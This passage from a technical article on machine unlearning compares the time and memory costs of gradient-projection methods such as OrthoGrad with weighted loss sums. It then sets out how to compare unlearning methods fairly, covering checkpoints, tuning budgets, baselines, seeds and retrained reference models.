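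In unlearning, the forget and retain losses usually come from different texts, so a weighted sum has to process both batches, just as projection does. Computing the gradients separately should therefore add little arithmetic beyond the projection itself, but in Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, explicit surgery took 1.8 times as long as the weighted sum. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) avoids the second gradient by training on one of its two tasks, chosen at random, at each step. It reports that this is enough to bring the cosine between the two tasks' gradients close to zero. Those tasks are not designed to conflict, so the shortcut may not work for unlearning.

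Memory is often the tighter limit. A second gradient for a model with seven billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per number. OrthoGrad needs one gradient for each retained example in the batch. Shamsian and colleagues used a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, for which each gradient takes about 344 MB at four bytes per number, or 3.5 MB if the developer trains only LoRA adapters. Layer bases are smaller. A basis of 128 directions for a layer with 4,096 inputs has about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full projection matrix.

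Decompositions add relatively little computation. In OrthoGrad's step on the full transformer, the QR decomposition used 2.9 trillion of the 29.8 trillion operations, and computing the gradients used the rest. For subspaces built from layer inputs, the decomposition happens once, before unlearning, and in KUDA it took less than 20 minutes.

Total time also depends on how many steps a method needs. The table gives the time in seconds that each method took on ImageNet with the same transformer. NegGrad+ uses a weighted sum of losses, and GDR-GMA projects average gradients.

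| Method | Random pictures | One class |
|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 2,112 | 594 |
| GDR-GMA | 1,105 | 654 |
| OrthoGrad | 2,657 | 1,239 |

On random pictures, projecting average gradients took about half as long as the weighted sum, and OrthoGrad took only 26 per cent longer. On a single class, OrthoGrad took twice as long.

Tuning loss weights can take longer than projection. Yang and colleagues searched 20 sets of weights on Cityscapes. The best set slightly outperformed separate models on average, while equal weights were 10.6 per cent worse. Each run was fast, but the whole search took about as long as seven runs of GradNorm, a method that adjusts the weights during training. At Zhou and colleagues' timings, a sweep of nine weights would take five times as long as one run of gradient surgery. Projection could therefore save time overall by making the sweep unnecessary, provided that its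 own settings need little tuning.

### A fair test

A fair comparison measures methods at the same level of forgetting. The developer sets a target in advance, saves checkpoints often, and uses the first checkpoint from each method that reaches the target. Shamsian and colleagues take a similar approach when forgetting randomly chosen pictures. They stop unlearning once accuracy on those pictures has fallen to about the original model's test accuracy, then compare methods on test accuracy alone.

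Frequent checkpoints are important because forgetting can be abrupt. In the speech-recognition tests, unlearning was meant to stop when the error rate on the forgotten recordings reached 75 per cent, but the error jumped so quickly that every version of OrthoGrad ended above 90 per cent on average. When the target is chance accuracy, the loss on the correct answers is a finer measure because it keeps changing after accuracy stops falling.

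Every method should also get the same tuning budget, measured in computing time rather than number of trials. Developers should search over the learning rate and the ratio of the weights together, and extend the grid whenever the best value lies at its edge. They should tune on one set of questions and report results on another. On CelebA, Xin and colleagues found that every method they compared had lower errors on the validation data used for tuning than on the test data.

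Two more baselines would help isolate the effect of projection. The first is NGDiff, which changes the loss weight during training. Comparing it with projection would show whether a changing weight is enough to get the same results. The second is a model trained with a fixed retain weight, set to the average effective retain weight recorded during a projection run. If this model does as well as the one trained with projection, the projection was only a way of finding a good weight.

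Researchers need to report retention scores for each task, with closely related knowledge listed separately. An average can hide the loss of one small ability, and its weights can determine which method scores higher. In Xin and colleagues' translation tests, MGDA scored higher than PCGrad when French counted for 90 per cent of the score and lower when the languages counted equally.

Repeating the comparison with several random seeds shows whether a difference of a point or two is more than noise. Repeating it with different forget sets is just as important, because OrthoGrad's test results varied across speakers. At least one repetition should also shift the learning-rate grid, since changing only the seed does not reveal the uncertainty from a coarse grid.

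When the goal is to remove the forget set's influence, the target is a model retrained without that set, if retraining is feasible. This model must be trained on all the remaining data, not just the sample used during unlearning. When Shamsian and colleagues retrained an ImageNet classifier on only their 10,000 retained pictures, its test accuracy was 5.7 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent for the original, which was too low for it to serve as a reference. For hazardous knowledge, the target is full removal, and the original model is the reference for everything that should stay.
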